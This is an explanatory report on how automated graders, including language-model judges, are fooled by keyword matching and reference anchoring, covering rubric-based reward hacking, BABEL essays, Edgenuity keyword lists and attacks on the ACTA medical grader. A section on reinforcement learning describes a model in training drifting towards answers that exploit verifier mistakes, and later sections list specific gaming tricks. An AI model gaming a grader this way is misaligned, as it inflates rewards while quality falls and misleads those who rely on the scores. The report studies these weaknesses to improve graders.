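# Keyword Matching and Reference Anchoring in Automated Graders That Use Rubrics or Reference Answers

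## How graders use rubrics and reference answers, and how their errors are measured

An automated grader is a program that marks written answers. Examination boards have used them to mark essays and short answers for decades. Developers of language models now also use one model, called a judge, to mark what another has written. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines this practice broadly as evaluation by a language model according to rules, criteria or preferences set beforehand.

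Many graders use a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria, often weighted, or a reference answer, which is an answer supplied to the grader as correct or exemplary. Either can raise accuracy, but each also introduces its own errors. In keyword matching, the grader gives credit because the expected words appear, whether or not the response makes the point those words should express. In reference anchoring, the grader scores a response by how closely it resembles the reference, so a correct but different answer loses marks.

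### What the grader receives

In holistic grading, the judge has no rubric or reference answer and gives one overall score or a preference between two responses. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes prompts for holistic, reference-guided and rubric-guided grading. The holistic prompt gives the judge the question and the response and asks it to rate overall quality from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent), with no further guidance.

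The reference-guided judge also receives a reference answer and is told to rate the response against it as a benchmark. The rubric-guided judge receives a list of criteria instead. In one version, it weighs the criteria itself and still returns a single number from 1 to 10. In the other, it returns a yes or no for each criterion, and a program adds up the weights of the criteria marked yes. A judge or program that returns such yes-or-no verdicts is called a verifier, as is one that decides whether a response matches a reference answer.

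Rubrics came to this field from educational measurement, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Han, Yan and colleagues, 2026). In that paper, a rubric is atomic when each criterion is a minimal proposition that the grader marks only as met or not met. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source grading framework, sends each criterion to the judge in a separate request, because a judge that marks several qualities together tends to let its assessment of one affect the others.

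Graders often use rubrics and reference answers together. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for second-language teaching, gives the judge a reference answer and one rubric criterion at a time. Rubrics can also be based on reference answers. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write the criteria for each question using its reference answer. One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a man with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full requirement of 780 milliequivalents but recommends a cautious partial dose of about 150. The rubric gives its highest weight to a clear recommendation of about 150. A response that argued for a different cautious dose would miss that criterion regardless of its merits, so a rubric can anchor grading to the reference answer even when the judge never sees it.

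### Why graders came to need these aids

A program can check the final answer to a sum, but it can't check an essay or advice to a patient in the same way. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE counted the words that a translation or summary shared with a reference text. Gu and colleagues note that such measures often miss deeper nuances and perform poorly on open-ended writing. A holistic judge can grade any kind of response, but its single score does not show which parts earned or lost marks. Scoring each criterion separately does show this, and it lets a developer find out which criteria the judge applies unreliably.

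Another reason to give graders a rubric or reference answer is consistency. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six judges (two language models, each at three levels of reasoning effort) mark model-written answers to twelve questions from Taiwanese national examinations. The judges marked the same answers with the full rubric, which included the official answer; with the official answer alone; and with neither. Agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation (roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between judges), was 0.880 with the full rubric, 0.888 with the official answer alone and 0.628 with neither. The official answer therefore accounted for nearly all of the gain in agreement. Scores also rose by 0.074 of full marks when judges had neither aid. The study used only twelve questions, however, and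 no human marked the answers. Judges who compare every response with the same text will also tend to agree even where that text misleads them, so high agreement does not show that their scores are accurate.

Developers also wanted a reward for training. Reinforcement learning had worked well in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. Rubrics offered a way to extend it to medicine, science and other fields that lack such a check.

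### HealthBench and the weighted score

HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, is the standard example of a rubric benchmark. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, each with its own rubric. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later Chinese benchmark, reports that HealthBench involved 262 physicians and has 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. *Health-SCORE* (2026) lists emergency referrals, context seeking and responding under uncertainty among HealthBench's themes.

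HealthBench gives each criterion a weight from −10 to 10. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces three criteria for a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. A response earns 9 points for telling the user directly how to relieve the strain and improve their posture, and 6 for advising them to text less and call more. It loses 5 for not advising the user to seek professional help if warning signs such as numbness appear. The grader, GPT-4.1, takes one criterion at a time and decides whether it holds. For a criterion with a negative weight, a yes means the response has the fault.

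Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn such verdicts into a score between 0 and 1. Let criterion $k$ have weight $w_k$, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the verifier decides that the criterion holds and 0 if it does not. Then

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The numerator is the total weight of the desired criteria that the response meets and the undesired criteria that it avoids. The denominator is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights.

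HealthBench subtracts the penalties and divides by the positive weights only, so a bad response can score below zero. On the three neck criteria alone, a response that gives only posture advice scores (9 − 5)/15, or 0.27, by HealthBench's rule and 9/20, or 0.45, by the formula above. For any one rubric, the two rules rank responses in the same order because each score is an increasing linear function of the other, but averages over many questions are not interchangeable. Under both rules, a response that misses a critical criterion can make up the lost points on easier ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines this weakness of weighted sums.

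### An invented example

Suppose the question is why ice floats on water. The rubric has three criteria:

- The response states that ice is less dense than liquid water (weight 5).
- The response explains that the molecules in ice form a lattice that holds them further apart (weight 3).
- The response attributes the floating to trapped air (weight −2).

The first of three responses is correct but does not use the standard wording: "Water swells when it freezes, so a litre of the solid weighs less than a litre of the liquid. The molecules lock into an open pattern with gaps between them. Air bubbles are not the reason." The second is only a list of terms: "Density; less dense; lattice; molecules; spacing; buoyancy." The third is a complete textbook answer: "Ice is less dense than liquid water, because freezing sets the molecules in a lattice that holds them further apart. The same mass takes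 up about nine per cent more room, so a block of ice floats with part of it above the surface."

A strict verifier passes a criterion only if the response states what the criterion describes. A word-matching verifier checks for the words "dense", "lattice" and "air". The holistic judge is given no rubric. Its marks here (7, 1 and 9 out of 10) are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Response | Strict verifier | Word-matching verifier | Holistic judge |
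|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in its own words | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| List of terms | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Complete answer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The word-matching verifier gives the correct paraphrase no marks because it misses both true statements and counts the denial of the air theory as an endorsement of it. It gives full marks to the list, which asserts nothing. The two verifiers agree on the complete answer, so a developer who tested the word-matching verifier only on good textbook answers would find no fault in it.

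Even the strict verifier gives the list 0.2, because the formula gives credit for not making the mistake about air. A blank page would also get 0.2. The strict verifier gives the paraphrase and the fuller answer the same score. The holistic judge scores the fuller answer higher, but we can't tell from the score whether it rewarded the extra fact or just the extra length.

The list exploits graders that give credit for echoed terms. A different error is giving credit to a response that meets a criterion in form only. Suppose the rubric also asked for a caution about the limits of the explanation, and a response ended with "other factors may apply". A verifier could pass that sentence without misreading anything, even though the reader would learn nothing from it. The criterion is then partly at fault, and a count of misread criteria will not reveal that. The remaining error is rejecting a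 correct answer because it differs from the reference. If the complete answer were the reference, a judge that compared texts closely might mark the paraphrase down for never mentioning density.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning from a grader, the model in training (the policy) writes several responses to the same prompt, 16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues and of Mahmoud and colleagues. The training verifier receives the rubric, which the policy does not see, and its verdicts on each response yield a single number, the reward. Both groups use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares each reward with the average for responses to the same prompt and adjusts the policy to make responses like the better-scoring ones more likely and responses like the others less likely. This repeats with new prompts over hundreds of steps.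 The process does not distinguish points earned by better content from points the verifier gave by mistake. If lists of terms outscored correct paraphrases, as they do under the word-matching verifier above, training would push the policy towards lists. This outcome, in which the measured reward rises while the quality it should track stalls or falls, is called reward hacking.

### Counting the errors

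The false positive rate is the share of criteria the verifier passes among those that should fail, and the false negative rate is the share it fails among those that should pass. Both rates can also be calculated over whole responses when the verifier gives one verdict per response. In the ice example, with the strict verifier as the standard, five of the nine verdicts should be no, and the word-matching verifier returns yes on three of them, a false positive rate of 60 per cent. The other four verdicts should be yes, and it returns no on two of them, a false negative rate of 50 per cent. A false positive on a criterion with a negative weight lowers the response's score instead of raising it, as happens here with the criterion about trapped air.

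Published figures do not always use these denominators. Mahmoud and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini, when verifying medical responses, agreed with a panel of stronger judges on 82.9 per cent of criteria, with 10.3 per cent false positives and 6.8 per cent false negatives. These figures add up to 100 per cent, so each is a share of all criteria. If half the criteria should have failed, the false positive rate as defined here would be about 21 per cent, twice the published figure.

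These error rates also depend on who decides what should pass. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) finds that physicians disagreed in 22.5 per cent of 29,511 cases in which two or more of them judged the same response against the same criterion. Some apparent errors by automated graders therefore reflect disagreement among the people who set the standard. Arora and colleagues compared HealthBench's own grader with those physicians and reported a macro-F1 of 0.709. Macro-F1 averages a grader's performance on "met" and "not met" verdicts so that the more common verdict does not dominate, and a perfect score is 1. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written medical summaries, repeated the comparison on a sample of 3,000 cases and obtained a similar score of 0.707 for GPT-4.1.

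No physician is available during training, so researchers use stronger judges instead. Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of three models from different companies, which is not used in the training, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a single stronger judge from another model family. Both papers caution that these judges are not ground truth.

For responses altered on purpose, the usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of altered responses that mislead the judge under a rule fixed in advance. The rate can depend a good deal on that rule. Suppose a judge correctly fails 90 of 100 wrong answers. An experimenter then appends the expected terms to all 100, and the judge passes 40, including the 10 it passed before. The rate is 40 per cent if every wrong answer that passes after the change counts as a success, but 33 per cent if only changed verdicts count, because 30 of the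 90 answers that failed before now pass.

These rates don't by themselves show that the rubric or reference caused the errors, because a judge using neither might have made the same mistakes. Testing this requires grading the same responses with and without the aid. When Lin removed the rubric and official answer from questions that had them, agreement between judges fell to 0.628. Comparing different questions would have exaggerated the effect, because the intraclass correlation was 0.466 on the six questions whose sources publish no rubric and at least 0.944 on the rest. Those six were mostly free-form writing, where all the answers earned similar marks, which lowers the correlation. In absolute terms, the judges disagreed no more on them than on most of the other questions.

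The conditions with and without the aid should also differ only in the aid, but "without a rubric" covers a range of prompts. Gunjal and colleagues give their holistic judge just a scale from 1 to 10. Mahmoud and colleagues have their rubric-free judges compare two responses, and they give those judges definitions of five qualities to score, including conciseness and factual correctness, and an instruction to count false claims. When such judges' verdicts differ from those reached with a rubric, the cause may be the instructions in their own prompts as well as the absence of the rubric.

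## Essays written to fool essay-scoring programs

Ellis Page, who developed the first essay-scoring program in the 1960s, distinguished the quality a marker cares about from the features a computer can count in its place. A program can't judge whether a word is apt, but it can count the words in an essay that aren't on a list of common ones, and students with better diction probably use more uncommon words. Perelman (2020) argues in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that essay scoring has hardly moved beyond this approach. He compares the countable features to shelves of books in a house, which suggest that the owner is well read, although anyone can buy books by the foot.

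### How e-rater turns features into a score

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE examination for admission to graduate schools, has used a program called e-rater to score essays since 1999, according to Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*. For the 2014 version, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, list nine features. Three of them cover errors of grammar, usage and mechanics. The rest measure development, organisation, sentence variety, the rarity of the vocabulary, the length of the words, and how correctly the writer uses prepositions and common word combinations. A linear regression combines the nine into a predicted score:

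$$\hat{s} = b_0 + \sum_{j} b_j\,x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the essay's value on feature $j$, $b_j$ is that feature's weight, and $b_0$ is a constant. The developers choose the weights that bring the predicted scores closest to the marks human readers gave a large collection of essays. Those readers used a rubric, but e-rater does not check essays against it, so the rubric influences e-rater's scores only through the readers' marks. None of the nine features compares the essay with the question. Separate checks, which ETS calls advisories, flag essays that seem off topic or too repetitious, and in high-stakes tests a flagged essay typically goes to a human.

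Length earns credit because people who write well under time pressure also tend to write more, and the regression reflects this correlation. Perelman adds that e-rater calculates development and organisation from the number of discourse elements (roughly, paragraphs) and their average length. A padded essay therefore looks much like one whose author had more to say. The effect also lowers the scores of short texts. When an advocate of automated scoring ran the 271-word Gettysburg Address through several early programs, it received only 2s and 3s.

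Rare and long words earn credit in the same way, but a few of them may not change the score. Cahill and colleagues describe an experiment in which ETS researchers replaced up to 5 per cent of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80 and 90 per cent of the essays kept the same e-rater score. Perelman replies that 5 per cent of a 200-word essay is only ten words, far fewer than a determined candidate could memorise.

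Some programs, such as EASE, an open-source scorer from the online-course provider edX, also count the words that an essay shares with the question. Copying from the question then raises the score directly, whether or not the writer answers it. Higgins and Heilman (2014), whose work Cahill and colleagues summarise, tested each of three open-source scorers for short answers with extra length, words from the question and general academic vocabulary. Some of these tricks had large effects, but their size varied greatly between scorers, and the researchers concluded that nobody could predict a scorer's susceptibility from its design alone.

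### The challenge to e-rater

ETS organised an early test of these weaknesses. For *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) asked experts in writing, computational linguistics and related fields to write essays that e-rater would score higher or lower than they deserved. Human experts then marked the same essays. Raising a score proved easier than lowering one. Writers raised their scores by repeating paragraphs over and over, varying their sentence structure, adding sophisticated vocabulary and inserting phrases that signal an argument, such as "on the other hand".

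In the challenge, human readers came within one point of each other on 92 per cent of the essays, while e-rater came within one point of the readers on 65 per cent, according to a bibliography on machine scoring by NCTE, the American association of English teachers. The essays were therefore not unusually hard for people to mark. But experts had written them to cause errors, so the 65 per cent is not a measure of how often e-rater went wrong with ordinary candidates. ETS responded by patching e-rater against the most blatant trick. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) report in *Stumping e-rater* that later versions flag this kind of repetition and send the essay straight to human raters.

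### BABEL and the ETS detector

Repetition is easy to flag because it leaves an obvious pattern. In 2014 Perelman, a former director of writing programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three undergraduates built a harder test, the BABEL generator. The user enters one to three keywords, and the program fills grammatical sentence patterns with long, rare words loosely related to them. Given "snow" and "holidays", it produced sentences such as "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?"

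Perelman submitted BABEL essays to an ETS practice website for the GRE, which asks test-takers to argue for a position and to analyse someone else's argument. The generator normally produced about 500 words. Since e-rater accepted up to 1,000, he also made longer essays by generating two from the same keywords and shuffling their paragraphs together. All 38 essays in his results scored between 4 and 6 on a six-point scale. Of the 16 that received a 6, 14 were between 950 and 999 words long. *BABEL Generator* separately mentions one more essay, which received a 0 as off topic and a warning that it was too long to score accurately.

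These were practice scores from e-rater alone. ETS says that in the real GRE a trained person also marks each essay. If the two scores disagree, a second person marks it and the final score is the average of the two human marks. Gibberish would be unlikely to earn a 6 under that arrangement, but only because a person also marks the essay.

Cahill and colleagues, two of them at ETS, confirmed Perelman's finding on a larger scale by generating 106,239 BABEL essays for 100 questions from five writing tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 and flagged none. The 2016 version, which had new features for grammaticality, coherence and the use of source material, lowered many scores to 3 on three of the tasks. Scores did not change on a task that asks candidates to compare two sources.

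To catch such essays, the researchers trained a classifier on BABEL essays and on genuine ones with similar e-rater scores. It sorted all 41,260 essays in a test set correctly, using only the features that e-rater already measured. E-rater's regression keeps raising the score as vocabulary gets rarer, however extreme it becomes, whereas the classifier learned that BABEL's vocabulary was so rare that its values did not overlap with those of real students. On 434,656 essays from actual tests, the classifier flagged 90 across all five tasks (the 76 in the paper's abstract is the figure for one task). Human markers had given 89 of those a 1 or judged them unscorable.

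The researchers also tried a more general check for text whose words do not belong together. It represents each content word as a list of numbers, based on the words that appear near it in a large collection of news, and averages the similarity of every pair of words in the essay. BABEL essays had lower average similarity than genuine essays on all five tasks. The two groups overlapped little on four tasks but considerably on the source-comparison task, where any cut-off would either miss some BABEL essays or flag some genuine ones.

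Perelman objects that the detector addresses a problem that doesn't arise in practice, because candidates cannot run BABEL in an examination room. They can, however, memorise long words and stock passages. Cahill and colleagues accept that BABEL is an extreme case and that essays mixing some nonsense with sensible text would be harder to identify, but they doubt that a little nonsense would fool e-rater as effectively. Some evidence from real candidates supports Perelman. ETS researchers found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher, on average, than human raters did. They suggested that coaching schools might be part of the reason, since a memorised passage can be grammatical and well organised but only loosely relevant. The difference could have other explanations, so it does not establish that candidates were fooling the program.

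Anyone writing outside an exam room can now use a language model to produce a fluent essay. Checks for gibberish don't catch these essays because the text makes sense. *AI-generated Essays* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports that e-rater also has limitations with them and recommends new features that capture deeper thinking.

### Keyword lists at Edgenuity

In 2020, when the pandemic had moved many classes online, pupils in American schools encountered a much cruder scorer. Edgenuity, a company that sells online courses, used software to mark some short written answers. One boy received 50 out of 100 for his first such homework. By trial and error, his mother worked out that he should write two full sentences and then add a "word salad" of every keyword that might apply, according to her posts quoted in The Independent. He scored 100 per cent on every assignment after that. Techdirt's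 *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* lists some of his keywords for a question about the advantages of Constantinople's location, including "wealth", "caravan", "ship", "India" and "China".

Other pupils described similar experiences to The Verge, a technology news site. One took his keywords from the article or video that the question was about, and others got full marks by copying the question into the answer box. Edgenuity did not answer The Verge's questions, but its help pages described the rule. According to the article, as reposted by the blogger Low (2020), answers to some questions scored 0 per cent if they contained no keywords and 100 per cent if they contained at least one. For other questions, the percentage depended on how many keywords the answer included.

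The one-keyword rule is strict keyword matching, with nothing to offset it. The word "caravan" alone would earn full marks, while a correct account of trade routes in other words would earn nothing. E-rater doesn't look for particular words, and BABEL fooled it with general signs of sophistication. The two cases are alike only in that what the program counts can differ from what the answer means.

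The accounts come from a handful of families, and none compares Edgenuity's marks with a teacher's marks for the same answers, so they don't show how many pupils gained from the trick or lost marks for unexpected wording. But the help pages make the accounts credible. More than 20,000 schools used the platform, according to Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system*, though short answers were only a small part of the work. Edgenuity said its algorithms should not "supplant" grading by teachers, according to a statement quoted by the education blog Curmudgucation (2020).

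### Neural scorers and the 2020 toolkit

People chose the features in e-rater and the keywords at Edgenuity, whereas a neural network learns from marked essays which patterns in the text predict the mark. In principle, this might bring its scoring closer to what an essay means. Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, tested four neural scorers and EASE on school essays from a public dataset with eight questions. They altered 2,600 responses by adding, deleting or changing up to a quarter of the text. The additions included song lyrics, extracts from speeches, repeated sentences, irrelevant facts and falsehoods.

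EASE gave a higher score to an average of 82 per cent of the altered responses, though usually only slightly higher. A recurrent neural network called LSTM-MoT did so for about 7 per cent. A memory network, also a neural scorer, raised the scores of about half of the responses that had text added, and by a large margin. Responses with added false statements scored at most marginally lower than those with added true ones, and responses with additions related to the question did not score higher than those with irrelevant additions.

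The researchers also submitted BABEL essays to all five scorers. They state that almost all the models gave these essays at least 60 per cent of the available range, but the average scores they report are less uniform. The table shows each average as a share of the range between the lowest and highest possible mark.

| Scorer | Approach | BABEL marks across the eight questions |
|---|---|---|
| SkipFlow | Neural network designed to measure coherence | 20–40% |
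| LSTM-MoT | Recurrent neural network | 30–57% |
| EASE | Counted features, including overlap with the question | 30–80% |
| Memory network | Comparison with stored sample essays for each grade | 60–100% |
| BERT-based scorer | Pretrained language model plus counted features | 87–97% |

The scorer with the most advanced language model gave the nonsense essays the highest marks. Its developers had trained it to recognise essays with shuffled paragraphs and essays on the wrong topic, but that did not help it detect this different kind of nonsense. Kabra and colleagues similarly found that training scorers on their own altered essays improved the results only marginally. The memory network gave full marks to gibberish on three questions, even though it compares each response with marked sample answers.

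The researchers also asked 200 people to mark altered responses. Some saw the original response with its score before marking the altered version, and others marked both versions. Depending on the alteration, between 69 and 92 per cent of raters gave the altered version a lower mark, and between 3 and 15 per cent gave it a higher one. The average drop ranged from 16 per cent of the original score for repeated sentences to 40 per cent for broken grammar. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because they saw both versions and could look for what had changed, whereas the programs scored each version separately.

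In *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism*, Parekh, Singla and colleagues (2020) examined why such large changes had so little effect on two of these scorers, SkipFlow and the memory network. Their method starts from an empty essay, moves towards the full one in small steps, and adds up how much each word contributes to the score. They then rebuilt each essay from its most influential words. On average, SkipFlow came within one point of its original score with 31 per cent of the words, and the memory network with 51 per cent. The order of those words hardly mattered. SkipFlow also gave almost no weight to anything after the first few lines.

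In the memory network, words such as "of", "to" and "are" influenced scores more than words about the subject. Obscure words such as "legerdemain" lowered scores in the memory network but raised them in e-rater, so rare vocabulary probably does not explain why the memory network gave BABEL text high marks. A student who had learned to fool e-rater with obscure words could lose marks by using them with the memory network.

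### A scorer built on a language model

Developers can tell a large language model what to look for, so they no longer have to rely on features such as word length. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested whether tricks that fooled earlier scorers also work on one that uses such models. Both work for Acuity Insights, which built the scorer and runs the test used in the study. The test presents students with scenarios, such as two friends disagreeing about how to lead a group project, and asks for short written responses. It is meant to assess skills such as collaboration and problem-solving, and spelling and style are not supposed to affect the score.

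Models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family first check responses for features of the skill in question, such as suggestions for resolving a conflict. A regression then weights these features to produce a score from 1 to 5. The developers built the system with 26,571 responses from 910 students, all marked by trained raters. The regression stage is much like e-rater's. The main change is that the features now describe what the student proposes to do.

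Walsh and Ivan chose 545 responses from 318 students, covering all 30 questions and the full range of scores. They added text to the end of every response and scored it again.

| Text added | Mean length (words) | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 3.11 |
| A second copy of the response | 107.4 | 2.82 |
| A sentence naming the skill being tested | 61.6 | 3.09 |
| A restatement of the scenario | 95.7 | 3.12 |
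| A stock sentence promising a respectful, non-judgmental approach | 66.0 | 3.28 |

Duplication lowered the average score by 0.29. In an earlier study that Walsh and Ivan cite, duplication had raised the scores given by another type of neural scorer by an average of 0.93 on a six-point scale. Restating the scenario made responses 77 per cent longer but had practically no effect on scores, so neither length nor words from the question earned credit by themselves.

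The stock sentence raised the average score by 0.17. Walsh and Ivan call this a very small effect and point out that the sentence contains some relevant content. Weaker students may have gained more than the average, however. The standard deviation of the scores fell from 1.17 to 1.02 when every response included the sentence, which could happen if low-scoring responses gained more than high-scoring ones. The paper does not break the result down by original score.

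Writing quality had little effect on scores, as the designers intended. Random spelling errors made almost no difference until they affected about 30 per cent of characters, by which point the text was barely legible. Rewriting the responses in simpler or more complex language changed the scores only slightly.

The researchers also paired responses with the wrong questions. The average score fell from 3.11 to 1.69 when the new question tested a different skill, but only to 2.38 when it tested the same skill. Just 13 per cent of the same-skill responses received the minimum score. Since the scale starts at 1, these responses kept about two-thirds of their original marks above the minimum. Walsh and Ivan regard the penalties as appropriate. The result also suggests that a student could earn a middling score by preparing one good answer about collaboration and using it for every question on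 that skill.

These results may not hold for other systems or tests, since Walsh and Ivan studied only one of each. They caution that less capable models may handle spelling errors less well. The system was also designed to ignore language quality, and its regression was trained on thousands of human marks. A developer who simply asks a language model for an overall score has neither advantage. The study did not test that approach, so it can't separate the language model's contribution from that of the design around it. Human raters did not mark the altered responses, so there is no independent standard for how much a duplicated answer or a stock sentence should have changed the score.

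The alterations were also mild compared with what the Edgenuity families tried. Walsh and Ivan added the same kind of text to every response, whereas a student who sees a score after each attempt can keep whatever works. They did not add bare lists of expected words, such as "empathy, compromise, active listening", so it is unknown whether their system would give marks for such a list. The closest thing they tried was the stock sentence, the only addition that noticeably raised scores.

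## Copied words and lists of diagnoses in medical short-answer exams

An answer in a medical exam may be only a few words long. One question describes a 26-year-old man with tingling fingers and toes, spreading weakness and no tendon reflexes, two weeks after a respiratory infection, and asks for the most likely diagnosis. "Guillain-Barré syndrome" and "acute immune-mediated polyneuropathy" are both correct, though they have no words in common. The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which sets exams for American medical schools, built a grader called ACTA that can recognise such equivalents. NBME researchers later tested whether students who did not know the answer could fool it.

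### How ACTA marks an answer

An earlier program for clinical answers, INCITE, compared the spelling of each answer with scored answers and lists of known variants. ACTA (Suen, Yaneva and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a language model, Sentence-BERT, to turn each answer into a list of numbers, called a vector. It measures the similarity of two answers by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

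Before ACTA can mark anything, it needs answers that people have already scored as correct or incorrect. Training pairs each scored answer with every other answer to the same question. Let $d$ be 1 minus the cosine, and let $y$ be 1 if the two answers have the same score and 0 if they do not. Training adjusts the language model to reduce

$$L = y\,d^2 + (1-y)\,\max(0,\;m-d)^2$$

The first term pulls answers with the same score together. The second pushes answers with different scores apart until their distance reaches the margin $m$, which Suen and colleagues set at 0.5. To mark a new answer, ACTA finds the most similar scored answer to the same question and copies its label. If the similarity between the two is below a threshold, a person marks the new answer.

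A higher threshold leaves more answers for people to mark but makes the automated marking more accurate. In one test with a threshold of 0.95, ACTA left 172 of about 2,500 answers for people and marked the rest with an F1 of 0.97. F1 combines the share of passed answers that were correct with the share of correct answers that passed. At a threshold of 0.65, ACTA left almost no answers for people, and F1 was still at least 0.95. Suen and colleagues also intended people to review candidates near or below the pass mark.

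ACTA does not use the question when grading. It bases each mark on a reference answer, but it has hundreds of these, including some wrong answers.

Now suppose a student hesitates between Guillain-Barré syndrome and myasthenia gravis, and writes down both. NBME's guidelines count that as incorrect. Suen and colleagues do not discuss such answers, but ACTA's design suggests why it might pass them. Sentence-BERT models of this kind build an answer's vector by averaging the vectors of its words, so the vector for the pair lies between those of the two diagnoses. If the two contribute equally and the cosine between them is $c$, the cosine between the mixed answer and either diagnosis alone is

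$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

With $c$ at 0.5, this comes to 0.87. The mixed answer is equally close to the right diagnosis and the wrong one, so its label depends on which scored answers lie nearest. Those are more likely to be correct answers, which made up about 65 per cent of the answers in Suen and colleagues' data for 71 questions and came in many spellings and abbreviations, while few students or none may have proposed that particular wrong diagnosis. Training won't correct the error unless enough students have listed several diagnoses, because only pairs that include such answers give examples of a wrong diagnosis spoiling a right one.

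A strict threshold should stop some of these answers. At a threshold of 0.95, an evenly mixed answer would get an automatic mark only if $c$ were at least about 0.81, meaning that the two diagnoses had similar vectors. This is a simplification, because the language model also adjusts each word's vector to the words around it.

### What simulated gaming earned

In *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*, Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested ACTA on 71 questions from an end-of-semester medicine exam, with 36,735 answers from 24,235 students in the United States and Canada. After training on about 70 per cent of the answers, ACTA marked the rest with an F1 of 0.98.

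They then generated answers that a student without the necessary knowledge might try. The first group consisted of words picked at random from the case description, sometimes consecutive and sometimes restricted to medical terms. The second consisted of case summaries written by ChatGPT. The third mixed the correct answer with plausible wrong ones. The researchers labelled every simulated answer incorrect, although three exactly matched real correct answers.

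ACTA passed 6.1 per cent of the answers made of copied words, 18.9 per cent of the summaries and 43.5 per cent of the mixed answers. Its pass rate for real wrong answers can't be worked out from an F1 of 0.98 alone, but it could have been as high as about 6 per cent if about 65 per cent of the real answers were correct, as in the earlier data. Copying words from the question may therefore have worked no better than guessing a wrong diagnosis.

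Some questions were probably easier to game than others. In the researchers' vector plots for two questions, the simulated answers overlapped heavily with the correct ones on one question and were separate from them on the other. The paper does not give the similarity threshold or the number that fell below it, so these rates don't show how many simulated answers would have reached a human marker in a live exam.

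An earlier NBME study by Baldwin and colleagues (2025), summarised by Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues, found a similar pattern in a similarity-based grader. Listing several answers, only one of them correct, succeeded 57 per cent of the time. Five strategies that used only material from the question, including one that used keywords chosen by a subject expert, succeeded between 6 and 16 per cent of the time.

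Copying the question, which had worked at Edgenuity, earned little here, because under a similarity-based grader an answer must resemble one that a person has passed. A mixed answer has that resemblance because it contains the right diagnosis. Writing one also takes some knowledge, and a student unsure which of two diagnoses is right gains by naming both if the grader accepts the answer.

### Training on simulated gaming

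As a remedy, Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues added simulated answers, labelled incorrect, to the training data. In the first experiment they added 70 per cent of each kind and tested ACTA on the remaining 30 per cent. In the second they trained it on two kinds and tested it on the third, to find out whether the defence would work against a kind that was not in the training data.

| Simulated answer | Number generated | Passed before | Passed after training on all three kinds | Passed after training on the other two kinds |
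|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words copied from the question | 14,657 | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Summary of the case | 573 | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Right and wrong answers mixed | 584 | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% |

Training on all three kinds worked well, and F1 on real answers stayed high. Results varied more for tricks left out of training. ACTA handled summaries almost as well without examples of them, perhaps because they share so many words with the copied text. Without examples of copied words, however, it passed slightly more of them than before. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues conclude that training on known strategies helps ACTA recognise unknown ones, but their figures support this only for summaries and mixed answers.

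The fall for mixed answers is surprising, because neither copied words nor summaries could have taught ACTA to reject a right diagnosis listed among wrong ones. It may have learned a cruder rule, such as that wordy answers tend to be incorrect. That rule would also reject a right diagnosis written at unusual length. F1 on real answers stayed at 0.98 in this experiment, so any such harm was too rare to noticeably lower the overall score, but the paper doesn't report results for long correct answers separately. It warns that such defences could penalise legitimate variation in language, especially among non-native speakers.

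The researchers also combined ACTA with four language models pretrained on medical and scientific text. The best combination cut the rates for unfamiliar tricks to 4.0 per cent for copied words and 2.9 per cent for summaries, but left mixed answers at 6.8 per cent.

No student wrote any of the simulated answers. In the first experiment, the same procedures also produced both the training and test examples for the same 71 questions, which makes the test easier than a real exam would be. Students who learned that lists no longer worked would presumably try something else.

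### GPT-4 on the same tricks

Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues also had GPT-4 mark 100 answers of each simulated kind and 100 real ones. They tried three prompts. The first gave the question and the student's answer, the second added examples of correct answers, and the third kept the examples but dropped the question. They report results only for the first prompt, which performed best overall. With it, GPT-4 passed 11 per cent of the answers made of copied words, 3 per cent of the summaries and 1 per cent of the mixed answers.

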